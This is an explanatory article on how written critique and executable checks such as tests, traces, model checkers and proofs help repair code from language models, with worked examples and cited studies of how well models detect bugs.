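# Verbal and executable feedback for code generation: what written critique can and cannot convey

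## What are verbal feedback and executable checks?

Code generation is the automatic writing of computer programs from a description of what they should do. Large language models now do much of this work, and their first attempts often contain errors. Verbal feedback, or written critique, is a statement in ordinary language of what is wrong with a program or how to fix it. A person or a model can write it. An executable check is anything that runs or mechanically analyses the program and returns a result. Tests are the most familiar kind, but others include compilers (which translate source code into a form that a machine can run), profilers (which measure where a program spends its time) and proof checkers.

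A human or model critic can comment on anything they notice in a program, including behaviour that nobody thought to test. An executable check covers only what its author designed it to test, but its result does not depend on how well anyone reads code.

### Requirements, tests and oracles

The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, the IEEE Computer Society's reference work on software engineering, defines a requirement at its most basic as a property that software must have to solve a real-world problem. Users mostly state requirements to a code model in prose. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave their model the opening of a Python function, with its name, inputs and docstring, which is a short English description of what the function should do. The model wrote the rest of the function.

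*Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023), a study of models that learn from written criticism, includes a small task of this sort. The task is to sum the three lowest positive numbers in a list, with one example given: for [10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 7], the answer is 37. The faulty program for this task is short.

```
def sum_three_smallest_nums(lst):
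    lst.sort()
    return sum(lst[:3])
```

The program sorts the list from low to high and adds the first three entries. On the printed example, it correctly returns 7 + 10 + 20 = 37. But it doesn't check that the numbers are positive, so on [-1, 0, 5, 6, 7] it adds -1, 0 and 5 and returns 4. The correct answer is 5 + 6 + 7 = 18.

A unit test can catch this mistake. It calls a single function on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A test can also be restated as a requirement. The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* notes that "given this input, we expect that output" becomes a requirement when "we expect" is changed to "the software shall produce". The guide presents this as one of several ways to write requirements down, with the advantage that test cases avoid the ambiguity of natural language. It also warns that a precise set of requirements can still be incomplete. Here, for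 instance, the printed example is precise, but the faulty program still passes it.

Somebody or something must also decide that 18 is the right answer. Software engineers call whatever makes this decision the oracle, which Barr, Harman and colleagues define in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. A tester can recognise a crash as a fault in nearly any program without knowing what the program is for. Wrong answers are harder to recognise. A formal specification or an earlier version of the software may supply the expected result, and where neither exists a person has to judge. Even the description of the three-lowest-numbers task does not settle what the function should return for [4, -2, 9], which has only two positive numbers, so anyone writing a test for that list must first choose an answer.

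An oracle can accept an incorrect program (false acceptance) or reject a correct one (false rejection). Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it accepts only correct behaviour and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour, and note that test oracles cannot in general be both. Human reviewers can make both errors, as can execution-free verifiers, which are models that judge a program by reading it without running it.

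### What pass@k measures

Chen, Tworek and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed every unit test for its problem. For this purpose they released HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. A model asked twice for the same program may write two different ones, so they reported pass@k: the estimated chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. Drawing exactly k programs and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. They therefore drew a larger number n, counted the c programs that passed, and computed for each problem

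pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the chance that a random choice of k programs contains nothing but failures. Suppose that a model writes ten programs for a problem and three of them pass. There are 45 ways to pick two of the ten, and 21 of those pairs consist of two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 53%. The score on a benchmark is the average over its problems.

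Pass@k depends on two assumptions. The first is that someone has tests to identify a correct program among the k candidates, since a user who receives ten candidates and no tests gains much less. The second, which *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses, is that the n programs are sampled independently from the same prompt. A repaired program violates this assumption because the model wrote it after seeing the failed one.

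### The correction loop

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, divide the process of correction into stages:

1. A model generates a program from the task description.
2. A computer runs the program on the tests. If it passes them all, the loop stops.
3. If it fails, a critic receives the program and the error message and writes a short explanation of what went wrong.
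4. A repairer receives the description, the program, the error message and the explanation, and writes a new version.
5. The computer runs the tests again.

The critic and the repairer may be the same model, and a single reply often contains both the explanation and the new program. Olausson and colleagues separate the roles so they can replace the critic and see how much the quality of the explanation matters. They include a written explanation because they consider raw error messages too general to guide a repair.

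Other loops have no critic. In *What Makes Large Language Models Reason in (Multi-Turn) Code Generation?*, Zheng, Decugis and colleagues (2024) return the result of each run directly to the model, which tries again until its program passes the public tests or it runs out of attempts. The final program counts as correct if it passes a separate set of private tests, which are not used for feedback. If the printed example were the only public test for the three-lowest-numbers task, the faulty program would pass on the first turn and the loop would end, so only a private test could expose the fault.

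Current coding agents run the loop themselves. *Best practices*, Anthropic's guide to its coding agent Claude Code, advises users to supply a check that the agent can run, such as a test suite, a build or a screenshot to compare with a design. The agent does the work, runs the check, reads the result and repeats until the check passes. Without a check, the agent stops when the work looks done, and the user has to notice every mistake. The guide also recommends having a second instance of the model review the changes with a fresh context, which adds verbal feedback to the loop.

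Every repair turn uses a generation that could have gone into a fresh program. Resampling, which means ignoring the failed program and asking the model for a new one, is a strong baseline. The model that Chen, Tworek and colleagues tested solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. A fair trial of a repair method therefore compares it with resampling at the same number of generations. Olausson and colleagues count every program the loop produces. For example, ten first attempts with one repair each produce up to twenty programs, so the result is compared with pass@20 for the same model without repair.

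Feedback can be used once to repair one program, or it can be used in training to change the model. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021) reports an experiment in which people gave a model up to four written hints on each of 50 problems. The share of problems solved rose from 30% to over 65%, but the hints did not help the model with its next task. In training, developers collect repaired programs that pass the tests and make the model more likely to write programs like them. Zheng and colleagues did this with execution feedback, discarding the runs that ended in a wrong program and training the model on the rest.

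### Kinds of feedback, in order of detail

The table shows what a repairer might receive about the faulty three-lowest-numbers program after it fails on [-1, 0, 5, 6, 7].

| Kind of feedback | For the example program |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Fail |
| Error message | Assertion error, with the line of the test that failed |
| Expected and actual output | Input [-1, 0, 5, 6, 7]: expected 18, got 4 |
| Trace | After sorting, the list is [-1, 0, 5, 6, 7]; the first three entries are [-1, 0, 5]; the program returns 4 |
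| Written diagnosis | The program adds the three lowest numbers, when the task asks for the three lowest positive numbers |
| Written instruction | Remove zero and all negative numbers before taking the first three |

How useful an error message is depends on the error. *CodeTransBenchmark* (2026), a study of program translation and repair, separates runtime errors, where the program crashes or runs out of time, from test failures, where it finishes with the wrong output. A crash usually produces a message about the program itself. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) contrasts a message about an undefined variable on line 12, which identifies exactly what to fix, with "expected 5, got 3", which shows only the symptom. The three-lowest-numbers program never crashes, so its error message can only describe the failed test.

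An input with its expected and actual output is a counterexample, a specific case on which the program does the wrong thing. Anyone can rerun it, and it proves the program wrong as long as the oracle is right. But it doesn't determine the general rule. The numbers 5, 6 and 7 are also the three highest in the list, so a program that adds the three highest numbers would pass this test. The printed example rules that program out, because the three highest numbers in that example add up to 150.

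A trace records the values of the program's variables as it runs. Here it shows -1 and 0 among the numbers the program is about to add, which helps the reader narrow down the fault. Adnan and Kuhn (2026) observe in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* that each kind of execution feedback contains the coarser ones, because the trace determines the output and the output determines the verdict. A trace therefore holds at least as much information about the fault as an output does, though a given model may not be able to extract it.

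The written kinds of feedback are harder to place on this scale. Execution feedback describes particular runs, while a diagnosis relates the program to the requirement and so applies to lists that nobody has tried. The human comment that Chen, Scheurer and colleagues print for this program contains a diagnosis, much like the one in the table, and an instruction that the code "needs to disregard negatives and 0". The comment is about as short as the trace and covers every possible input. But it could have been wrong, and a repairer who receives only the comment would have to work through the program again to check it.

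### Finding, stating and using an error

For a written critique to help, the critic has to find the error, describe it specifically enough to identify it, and give the repairer something it can turn into code. Being good at one of these tasks does not guarantee being good at the others. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) cites earlier work in which models could repair an error once they were told where it was but could not reliably find it themselves. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), which concerns self-correction in general, reports that GPT-3.5 detected 81.5% of its errors but corrected only 26.8%, while a Claude model detected 10.1% and corrected 29.1%. A model can correct more errors than it detects because it may solve the problem again and get it right.

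The three-lowest-numbers program shows how the failures differ. A critic who tries only the printed example gets 37 and approves the program, which still returns 4 for [-1, 0, 5, 6, 7]. Another critic sees the problem but writes that the program should ignore negative numbers. This is true but incomplete, because the program should also ignore zero. A repairer who follows this critique literally leaves the zero in the list, and the new program returns 0 + 5 + 6 = 11. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues found cruder versions of both failures when they asked InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, to criticise incorrect programs. It sometimes replied that the code was correct and sometimes restated the task without addressing what needed repair.

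Finally, the repairer may be unable to act on a critique even when it is correct and precise. For example, a repairer told to ignore negatives and zero might take the first three entries of the sorted list before removing the unwanted ones, which leaves only a single 5, so the code returns 5. The repair model that Chen, Scheurer and colleagues trained succeeded less often when a piece of feedback addressed more bugs. We can't tell from the final test result which of these failures occurred. Nor does a successful repair show that the feedback was correct, since InstructGPT's repairs were often correct even when its feedback was not. To find out whether the critic or the repairer is at fault, an experimenter has to change one and keep the other fixed.

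## Can a programming error be impossible to put into words?

Anyone who understands a reproducible programming error well enough can describe it in words. When written feedback fails to fix such an error, the fault may lie with the critic or the repairer, but not with language itself.

Anyone who can reproduce a failure can write down the input, the expected output and the actual output. For example, a report can say that the three-lowest-numbers program returns 4 on [-1, 0, 5, 6, 7] but should return 18. This also works for other programs because their inputs and outputs are finite strings of symbols, which can be included in a written report. Even a photograph is a list of numbers to the program that reads it. Some failures also depend on a random number, the time of day or the order in which two processes ran, so the reporter has to record those details too, but they are also finite. If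 a program hangs, the reporter can write that it returned nothing in an hour.

A program is text, so a critic who knows the corrected version can dictate it in English, line by line. This is laborious and blurs the boundary between words and code, but it means that every error with a known fix has at least one written description. That description may be far too long to be useful, and the critic may not know enough to write it.

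### What developers need from a bug report

People describe bugs to one another every day and developers fix many of them, which is further evidence that language is adequate. But it matters what the successful descriptions contain. In *What Makes a Good Bug Report?*, Bettenburg, Just and colleagues (2008) surveyed developers and bug reporters from the open-source projects Apache, Eclipse and Mozilla. They received 466 responses and kept the 345 that were internally consistent, 130 from developers and 215 from reporters.

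Developers chose the items they had used to fix bugs from a list of sixteen, and then chose up to three that had helped most. An item's importance is the share of developers who, having used it, put it in their top three. Reporters answered similar questions about which items they had provided and which were hardest to provide.

| Item in the report | Importance to developers | Difficulty for reporters |
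|---|---|---|
| Steps to reproduce the bug | 83% | 51% |
| Stack trace (the function calls in progress at a crash) | 57% | 24% |
| Test case | 51% | 75% |
| Observed behaviour | 33% | 2% |
| Expected behaviour | 22% | 3% |
| Code example | 14% | 43% |

The item that developers valued most, steps to reproduce, is usually written in prose, such as "open this file, then click that button". These steps let developers make the failure happen on their own machines, where they can observe it. A plain statement of what went wrong was easy to write but much less useful.

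Poor wording was a lesser problem. Among developers who had received reports with bad grammar, 16% put it among the three problems that delayed them most. The corresponding figures were 74% for incomplete information and 79% for errors in the steps to reproduce. One developer wrote that the biggest causes of delay are "not wrong information, but absent information". The reporters knew what developers wanted, and their ranking of the most helpful items closely matched the developers' own (a correlation of 0.84). But what they provided had almost no relation to what developers found important (a correlation of -0.04). Bettenburg and colleagues mainly blame a lack of tools for collecting the information.

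The Eclipse report with the highest rating combined words with code. It contained a short program, with instructions to run it, double-click an item in a tree and notice that the item did not expand. The next steps were to disable one part of the program, try again and see the item expand. All three developers who rated the report gave it full marks.

The survey covers experienced volunteers from open-source projects, who can ask a question when a report is unclear. A model that receives one paragraph of criticism may not be able to. Wording also had some effect. In a sample of 150,000 reports, developers fixed bugs sooner when the reports were easier to read, though they also did so when the reports contained stack traces.

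### The same facts in prose and in structured form

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) uses an experiment with language models to separate how a report is worded from what it contains, which a survey cannot fully do. The main test uses text games instead of programs. Each of the 50 generated games has three rooms, four objects and a two-step quest. A model reads the state of the game and writes a plan of up to four commands. Ordinary code, called the validator, then runs the plan and reports any command that is impossible at that point. The model has four attempts at each game.

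In one game a model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed. Ray and Goyal compared four kinds of feedback on such failures:

- The raw message stated that command 1 was not admissible in the current state of the game. (The validator counts from zero, so command 1 is the second command.)
- A short record gave the position of the failed command and quoted it: "open chest".
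- A prose version gave the position, the failed command and up to twelve commands that would have been valid at that point.
- A full record gave the same facts as the prose version under named fields, with a label for the type of failure.

After receiving the full record, the model examined the chest instead of opening it, took the spork and won. Ray and Goyal tested two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, on all 50 games with each kind of feedback.

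| Feedback | Games solved by Qwen | Games solved by Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Raw message | 28% | 16% |
| Short record, no alternatives | 36% | 18% |
| All the facts, in prose | 70% | 58% |
| All the facts, in a record | 72% | 58% |

The prose did almost exactly as well as the full record. The difference was one game for Qwen and zero for Llama. With 50 games, the experiment could miss a modest advantage, since the 95% interval for Qwen runs from 8 points in favour of prose to 12 points in favour of the record. But adding the facts, even in prose, raised both models' scores by 42 points. Qwen needed fewer calls with the full record, 130 over the 50 games compared with 147 with prose.

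Most of the gain came from the list of valid commands. Adding it to the short record raised success by 36 points for Qwen and 40 for Llama. The short record contained little new information, because every retry already included the rejected plan and the raw message gave the position of the failed command. Extra attempts did not make up for the missing information. On a subset of 15 games, Qwen won four with the raw message, whether it had four attempts or eight. With the full record, it won eleven when it had four attempts and twelve when it had eight.

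These results are better evidence about the format of feedback than about how much feedback helps with code. In a two-step quest, a list of valid commands nearly gives the answer, while a failed unit test cannot list the correct programs. Both models are also small and date from 2024.

Ray and Goyal tested programming with 15 tasks from HumanEval. They gave the validator one visible test per task and kept the full test suite for the final score. Qwen passed the visible test on all 15 tasks at the first attempt, so the loop never produced any feedback. But one of the programs failed a hidden test. No feedback format could have helped the model repair it, because the validator had no failure to report.

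### Errors that nobody has observed

People can find some errors, such as the one in the faulty HumanEval program, only by running the code. A critic may have nothing to write before anyone runs the hidden test, but can describe the failure in a sentence afterwards. Better writing would not help before the test, because the critic doesn't yet know about the error.

In principle, a critic could often find a failure without running the program. The code and input determine the output of many programs, so a patient reader can trace the code by hand. In practice, people and models miss some kinds of error much more often than others when they read code. A reader also cannot learn from the code alone how long it will take to run on a particular machine, or what another company's server will send back.

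A user who sees a button do nothing can describe the failure without any idea of its cause. Bug reporters told Bettenburg and colleagues that they often could not work out which component contained a bug. Their reports could describe the failure completely and still leave the developer to find the fault.

### Descriptions too exact for ordinary prose

A critic may know exactly what is wrong and still find prose a poor way to describe it. If a program crashes on a file of several million bytes, the critic could copy every byte into a report, but attaching the file makes more sense. Exact rules are also hard to state in prose, because everyday sentences tend to leave small details unspecified.

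In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1979) made the classic case for formal notation. He argued against having people program computers in their native languages, which supporters hoped would make life easier by giving the machine a larger share of the work. Dijkstra replied that the total amount of work is not fixed, because the person and the machine also have to communicate, and a badly chosen means of communication can create more work for both. He therefore favoured "narrow interfaces", which restrict what the two can exchange.

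Dijkstra supported this argument with the history of mathematics. In his account, Greek mathematics stopped advancing because it relied on words and pictures, and later progress depended on the symbols of Viète, Descartes, Leibniz and Boole. Symbols help because a few simple rules define which manipulations are legitimate, and these rules exclude many kinds of nonsense. In ordinary language, he wrote, it is easy to make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". He had earlier made a similar warning about MIRFAC, a compiler for a mixture of mathematical notation and plain English. Its familiar words would mislead a reader who knew the problem but not programming, because such a reader would probably be satisfied on recognising the problem.

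This argument about undetected mistakes doesn't rule out expressing an exact idea in words. The ninth-century mathematician Al-Khwarizmi explained entirely in prose how to solve quadratic equations. Symbols later made the same methods much easier to use and check.

Dijkstra also suspected that machines programmed in native languages would be as hard to build as to use. Developers have since built such machines, and many people use them. For example, Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. But these systems have not replaced formal notation, because the model translates the user's English into a programming language, and compilers and tests still operate on the resulting code.

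Formal notation does not always make mistakes obvious either. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers labelled the specification "strong", but a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because nothing requires the common elements to appear in the result. This case supports both sides of the argument. As Dijkstra would have hoped, the formal notation made it possible for an automated check to find the gap. Yet the experts had missed it, and the correction is easy to express in English: an element belongs in the result if and only if it is in both lists.

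### Errors that no single run can show

Some errors do not appear in any single run of a program. Suppose a program shuffles three cards by going through the three positions in turn and swapping the card there with the card in a randomly chosen position, which may be the same one. It makes three choices with three options each, so there are 27 equally likely sequences of choices. Three cards have only six possible orders, and 27 is not divisible by 6, so some orders must come up more often than others. Every result is a legitimate order of the cards, so a tester has no wrong output to report. A critic can still say in one sentence that the shuffle favours some orders over others, which no single counterexample could show.

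A correct program has to give the right answer on every input. However many runs succeed, the program may still fail on an untested input. This raises the question of whether a general method could determine whether any given program is correct.

In *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, Rice (1953) proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Rice's theorem covers only properties of a program's behaviour. Whether a program contains the word "return" is a property of its text, and a computer can easily check it.

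The three-lowest-numbers task can illustrate the reasoning. Suppose that someone had a perfect checker, which could always tell whether a function solves this task. They could give it the following function, where `correct_sum` is a correct solution and `other_program` is any program at all:

```
def candidate(lst):
    other_program()
    return correct_sum(lst)
```

If `other_program` eventually stops, the function then returns the right answer for every list. If `other_program` runs forever, the function never returns anything. The checker's result for `candidate` would therefore show whether `other_program` stops. Alan Turing proved that no method can determine this for every program, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

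Rice's theorem limits what people and machines can decide, but it doesn't limit what they can say. "This function returns the sum of the three lowest positive numbers for every list that has at least three" is a clear sentence whether or not anyone can prove it true. The theorem also gives execution no advantage over reading, because it rules out a perfect general checker of any mechanical kind, including one that runs programs.

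The theorem also does not rule out proofs about particular programs. Rice remarked that special methods will of course exist for particular functions. For example, a corrected three-lowest-numbers program removes zero and all negative numbers, sorts the rest and adds the first three. A short argument proves it correct, since only positive numbers remain after the removal and the sort puts the lowest three first.

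Automatic tools can produce such proofs if their users accept that they will sometimes fail. *Proving Program Termination*, by Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, describes tools that try to prove that a program always stops. The tools must never give a wrong answer, but they may return "unknown". Such tools have worked on practical programs such as Windows device drivers. Language models have since extended the range of proof. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 small programs that testers use to feed inputs to the libraries. They establish, within a mathematical model of the processor and operating system,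 that these programs will not crash on any input under 64 MB, which nobody could establish by trying the inputs one at a time.

A program that never crashes can still return the wrong answer. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They write for a company that sells verification, and they argue that as proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in specifying what the software should do.

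### When nobody has decided what the program should do

A critic can call an output wrong only by comparing it with what someone wanted. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one user may want [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of each number, while another may want [1, 3, 4], which drops every number that appeared more than once. A typical model writes a program for the first reading. That program is wrong if the user meant the second, but a critic with only the request and the program cannot tell which one the user meant.

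Executable checks do not solve this problem, because a test needs an oracle to decide whether the program's behavior is correct. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) explains that proofs have the same limitation, since nobody can formally guarantee that a program does what its user intended while the intention exists only in the user's mind and in an imperfect description. Lahiri concludes that the user is the only oracle for whether a specification is correct.

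A written description contains part of the intention, and a model can sometimes turn that part into a check. In an experiment Lahiri reports, models read descriptions of Java functions and wrote conditions the outputs should satisfy. These conditions caught one in eight of the real bugs in a standard collection. Someone may have to ask the user about the rest of the intention.

TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, uses concrete examples to clarify what the user wants. A model writes several candidate programs, and TiCoder looks for inputs that give different outputs. It then shows the user a possible test, and the user says whether the result is right. In one example, the user wants the elements that two lists share. The user accepts [2, 3] as the answer for [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4], but rejects [2, 2] as the answer for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. TiCoder then discards the programs that keep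 repeated elements. In a study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it.

The user in this example may never have thought about repeated elements before seeing the second test. Once they have rejected [2, 2], they can also say in words that each shared element should be listed only once.

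## Which errors do readers of code miss, and what does it take to see them?

Rounding errors, clashes between threads, side effects in distant functions, slow code and broken page layouts are easy to miss when reading source code, but running or measuring the program in the right way can expose each of them. Li and Shi (2026) propose a coverage principle in *Interaction Scaling*, which holds that feedback helps only as far as the instrument producing it can observe the broken property. For example, a test that compares return values will pass a function that takes an hour to return. Readers also have limited coverage, but it is harder to specify because it depends on skill, and models have become much better at reading some kinds of code since 2023.

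### Rounding errors

Computers store most fractions and very large numbers in floating point, a format with a fixed number of significant digits. The common double-precision version keeps 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. This is enough for most purposes, but not for the following expression, where `1e16` means 10 to the power of 16:

```
(1e16 + 1) - 1e16
```

The exact value of (1e16 + 1) - 1e16 is 1, but in double precision the result is 0. Neighbouring numbers of this size are 2 apart, so 1e16 + 1 falls halfway between two of them and the computer rounds it back to 1e16. Subtracting 1e16 then gives 0. Programmers call this loss cancellation, in which subtracting two nearly equal numbers removes the digits they share and leaves mostly rounding error.

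Nothing in the expression looks wrong, and with `1e6` in place of `1e16` it correctly returns 1. To see the error, a reader therefore has to know how large the numbers will be at this line. A programmer can expose the lost precision by repeating the calculation with more digits and comparing the results.

Recent models can nevertheless find many such errors by reading. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Floating-Point Error Classification* (Taldir, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models released between October 2023 and February 2026. The researchers wrote 90 short C programs and paired them with inputs to make 1,130 samples. For each sample, a model had to identify which of six error types would occur, including cancellation, division by zero, overflow (a result too large to represent) and underflow (a result so close to zero that it loses precision). The reference answers came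 from FPChecker, a tool that monitors arithmetic operations as a program runs.

Taldir and colleagues scored the models by F1, which penalises both missed errors and false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of errors the model correctly reported, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of errors it missed. A perfect score is 1. The best recent models, including gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 3.5 27B, scored above 0.9. All 17 models averaged 0.83 for division by zero but only 0.65 for underflow and 0.61 for cancellation. Those averages include some weak older models, so they understate what a current model can do.

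These results are strong evidence that floating-point errors can be explained in words. The models worked from source code and explained the errors in ordinary language. Their task was somewhat easier because the programs were only 10 to 30 lines long and the models were given the inputs that triggered the errors. A reviewer of a large program would have to think of those inputs.

Written guidance also helped models identify errors in code. Qwen 3 32B scored 0.67 when the prompt only listed the error types, 0.86 when it also defined them, and 0.89 when the model had to explain each answer. *One Bug, Hundreds Behind* (2025) reports a similar effect for bugs that recur across a codebase. Most models did no better than chance when they saw only the code, but a written rule describing the type of bug made precise detection possible.

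The runtime tool, FPChecker, also missed errors. The model gpt-oss-120b disagreed with it on 86 samples, and Taldir and colleagues found that the model was right on 28 of them. FPChecker did not monitor mathematical library functions such as logarithms, for instance, and it flagged risky tests for equality but not equally risky tests for inequality. Taldir and colleagues then rewrote the programs so that the tool would catch these errors. They did not correct for samples in which rounding errors built up until the result had lost 26 to 62 bits of accuracy, without any single operation that FPChecker would report. A model that warned about these samples was penalized for a false alarm.

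### Races between threads

A thread is a sequence of instructions that can run at the same time as others in the same program. Suppose that a counter starts at 0 and two threads each run this line once:

```
counter = counter + 1
```

A line that adds 1 to a shared counter looks like a single step, but the computer reads the counter, adds 1 and writes the result back. If two threads both read 0 before either writes, both write 1, and the counter ends at 1 instead of 2. This is a race condition, an error that depends on the order in which threads run.

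With three steps in each thread, there are 20 possible orders, and only the two in which one thread finishes before the other starts give the right answer. But threads this short usually do run one after the other, so a test could pass thousands of times. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 20!/(10! × 10!) = 184,756 ways, and an ordinary test run covers just one. A model checker systematically explores the possible orders up to a set limit, so it can find failures that ordinary tests miss.

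In *CONCUR*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) used the model checker Java Pathfinder to examine programs that 23 language models wrote for 115 concurrency problems. GPT-5 did best, with 77% of its first attempts passing, but the checker still reported six race conditions and two deadlocks (where threads wait for one another forever) in GPT-5's programs. These figures measure how often models make concurrency errors when writing code, but not whether the same models would notice the errors when reading it.

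Human readers caught errors that the checker missed. Huang and colleagues read a sample of 115 programs that the checker had accepted and found that nine were wrong. Four of the nine passed the wrong variables, a mistake that can make a program compute the wrong result without causing a race, a deadlock or a crash.

*Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (Bayer, Zetzsche and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 500 tasks that asked whether a C program had a particular property, such as freedom from data races (conflicting accesses to the same memory by different threads). The programs were up to 400 lines long, and formal verification tools had already established the answers. The models caught between 37% and 97% of the data races, with Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 sharing the top score, so a good reader can find most races in short programs without running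 them. However, only 50 programs had races, and programs written to challenge verification tools may not resemble those that developers usually review.

### Memory faults and endless loops

Bayer and colleagues tested four other properties in the same way. The table shows the share of violations that the models detected.

| Error | Weakest model | Strongest model | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
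| Invalid use of memory | 19% | 89% | 86% |
| Integer overflow | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| Program may never stop | 48% | 100% | 89% |
| Program can reach a forbidden line | 33% | 89% | 89% |
| Data race | 37% | 97% | 97% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was also right on 98% of the tasks where the property held, so it did not get these scores by reporting errors everywhere. Most of the models answered without a separate reasoning phase, which may have lowered their scores.

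One of the programs contains a loop that looks as if it must end:

```
while (x != 0) {
    x = x - 2;
}
```

Here `x` is an unsigned integer, a type that cannot be negative. If `x` starts at 4, the loop stops after two steps. If it starts at 1, subtracting 2 wraps it round to the largest value the type can hold, 4,294,967,295. That number and every number the loop reaches from it are odd, so `x` never equals zero. Tests that start at an even number will pass, so only an odd start such as 1 will reveal the hang. Mistral Large 3 identified the wrapping when it read the program but wrongly predicted that `x` would eventually reach zero.

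In another case, Devstral 2 read a program that writes 41 bytes into a 40-byte record. The model worked out both sizes correctly and pointed out the extra byte, but then approved the program because the write would probably not cause a crash. A tool that monitors memory accesses can report such a write even if the program keeps running.

Bayer and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to classify all 1,069 violations that the models had missed in one run. In 44% of cases, the model never considered the input or sequence of events that triggers the error. In 27%, it identified the error and then explained it away, as Devstral 2 did. Those models had put the error into words but misjudged it. A repairer who received only the final verdict would have had no reason to change the program.

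Longer programs were harder to judge. On programs of more than 100 lines, Claude Opus 4.7's detection rate fell from 92% to 83%, and the smaller Qwen3-32B's fell from 57% to 34%. Training can recover some of the loss. Bayer and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 3,208 reports from a symbolic execution tool, which treats a program's inputs as unknowns and works out the conditions that lead to each outcome. With this training and reasoning before answering, the model's detection rate rose from 49% to 67%. This suggests that part of the weakness comes from what models have learned.

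### Faults that involve several functions

The program from the three-lowest-numbers task has a second fault, which appears only when another part of the code uses the same list.

```
readings = [30, 10, 20, 40]
total = sum_three_smallest_nums(readings)
first_reading = readings[0]
```

The total is correct at 60, but the function sorts the caller's own list rather than a copy. By the third line the list has become [10, 20, 30, 40], so `first_reading` is 10 instead of 30. Someone who reads only these three lines has no reason to expect the change, and someone who reads only the function can see the sorting but cannot tell that the caller needs the original order. A unit test that compares the total with 60 passes, so a test has to inspect the list after the call to catch the fault.

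The order of the list is hidden state, which one part of a program changes and another relies on. Large programs have a lot of it. Ilić Vulićević (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection*, tested two small models, LLaMA 3.2 and Mistral 7B, on 349 real bugs from 17 Python projects. The models were given one function at a time and told that it contained a bug. They identified about 60% of the bugs that involved a missing check for an empty value. Of the bugs that involved several interacting components, LLaMA 3.2 identified 22% and Mistral 17%.

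These percentages are rough. Ilić Vulićević counted a reply as correct if it contained at least one new keyword from the developers' fix, so a reply could be marked correct by luck or marked wrong for describing the right fix in different words. The models were also far weaker than the current best, and a single function may not have contained enough information to explain a fault in several components.

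Giving the model more code doesn't necessarily help, however. *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) compared how well models detected security flaws in a function shown alone and shown with the code that calls it or that it calls. The models did best with the function alone. The extra code may have contained the relevant facts, but the models still had to find and connect them. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), a study at Tencent, points to a similar difficulty. Models that checked the warnings of an automatic bug finder did best on division by zero, where the patterns are simple, and worst on null pointers (references to nothing). Null pointer cases often depend on complicated conditions, and the models failed to track variables over several steps.

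Stronger models with better tools do much better but are still unreliable. *ICALL-BENCH* (2026) tested how well coding agents reason across the functions of compiled programs. The agents could use analysis tools but could not run the programs. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 81% of the cases, GPT-5.6 Sol on 72%, and the weakest system on 23%. An answer counts as a success if it contains no error detectable from the known facts, so the true rates may be lower.

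The bugs that models find also differ from those that developers choose to fix. *PROBE* (2026) set ten models to search whole repositories, and the best found 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed. A panel of model judges rated most of the models' other reports as real bugs. These tended to be local faults, such as wrong arithmetic or a wrong comparison. The maintainers more often fixed incomplete handling of inputs and errors in a library's public functions. To recognise those bugs, a critic has to know how other people will use the code.

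### Slowness and memory use

A program can return the right answer every time and still be too slow to use. The following function counts how many items of `a` also appear in `b`:

```
def count_shared(a, b):
    return sum(1 for x in a if x in b)
```

If `b` is a list, Python may compare each item of `a` with every item of `b`. Two lists of ten items need at most 100 comparisons, but two lists of 100,000 items may need 10 billion. If the caller passes `b` as a set, a structure that supports quick searches, each search takes roughly the same time regardless of how many items the set holds. The function's code and result are the same in both cases. Memory use can also depend on the input. A program that loads an entire file into memory works well on small files but may fail on a file larger than the machine's memory.

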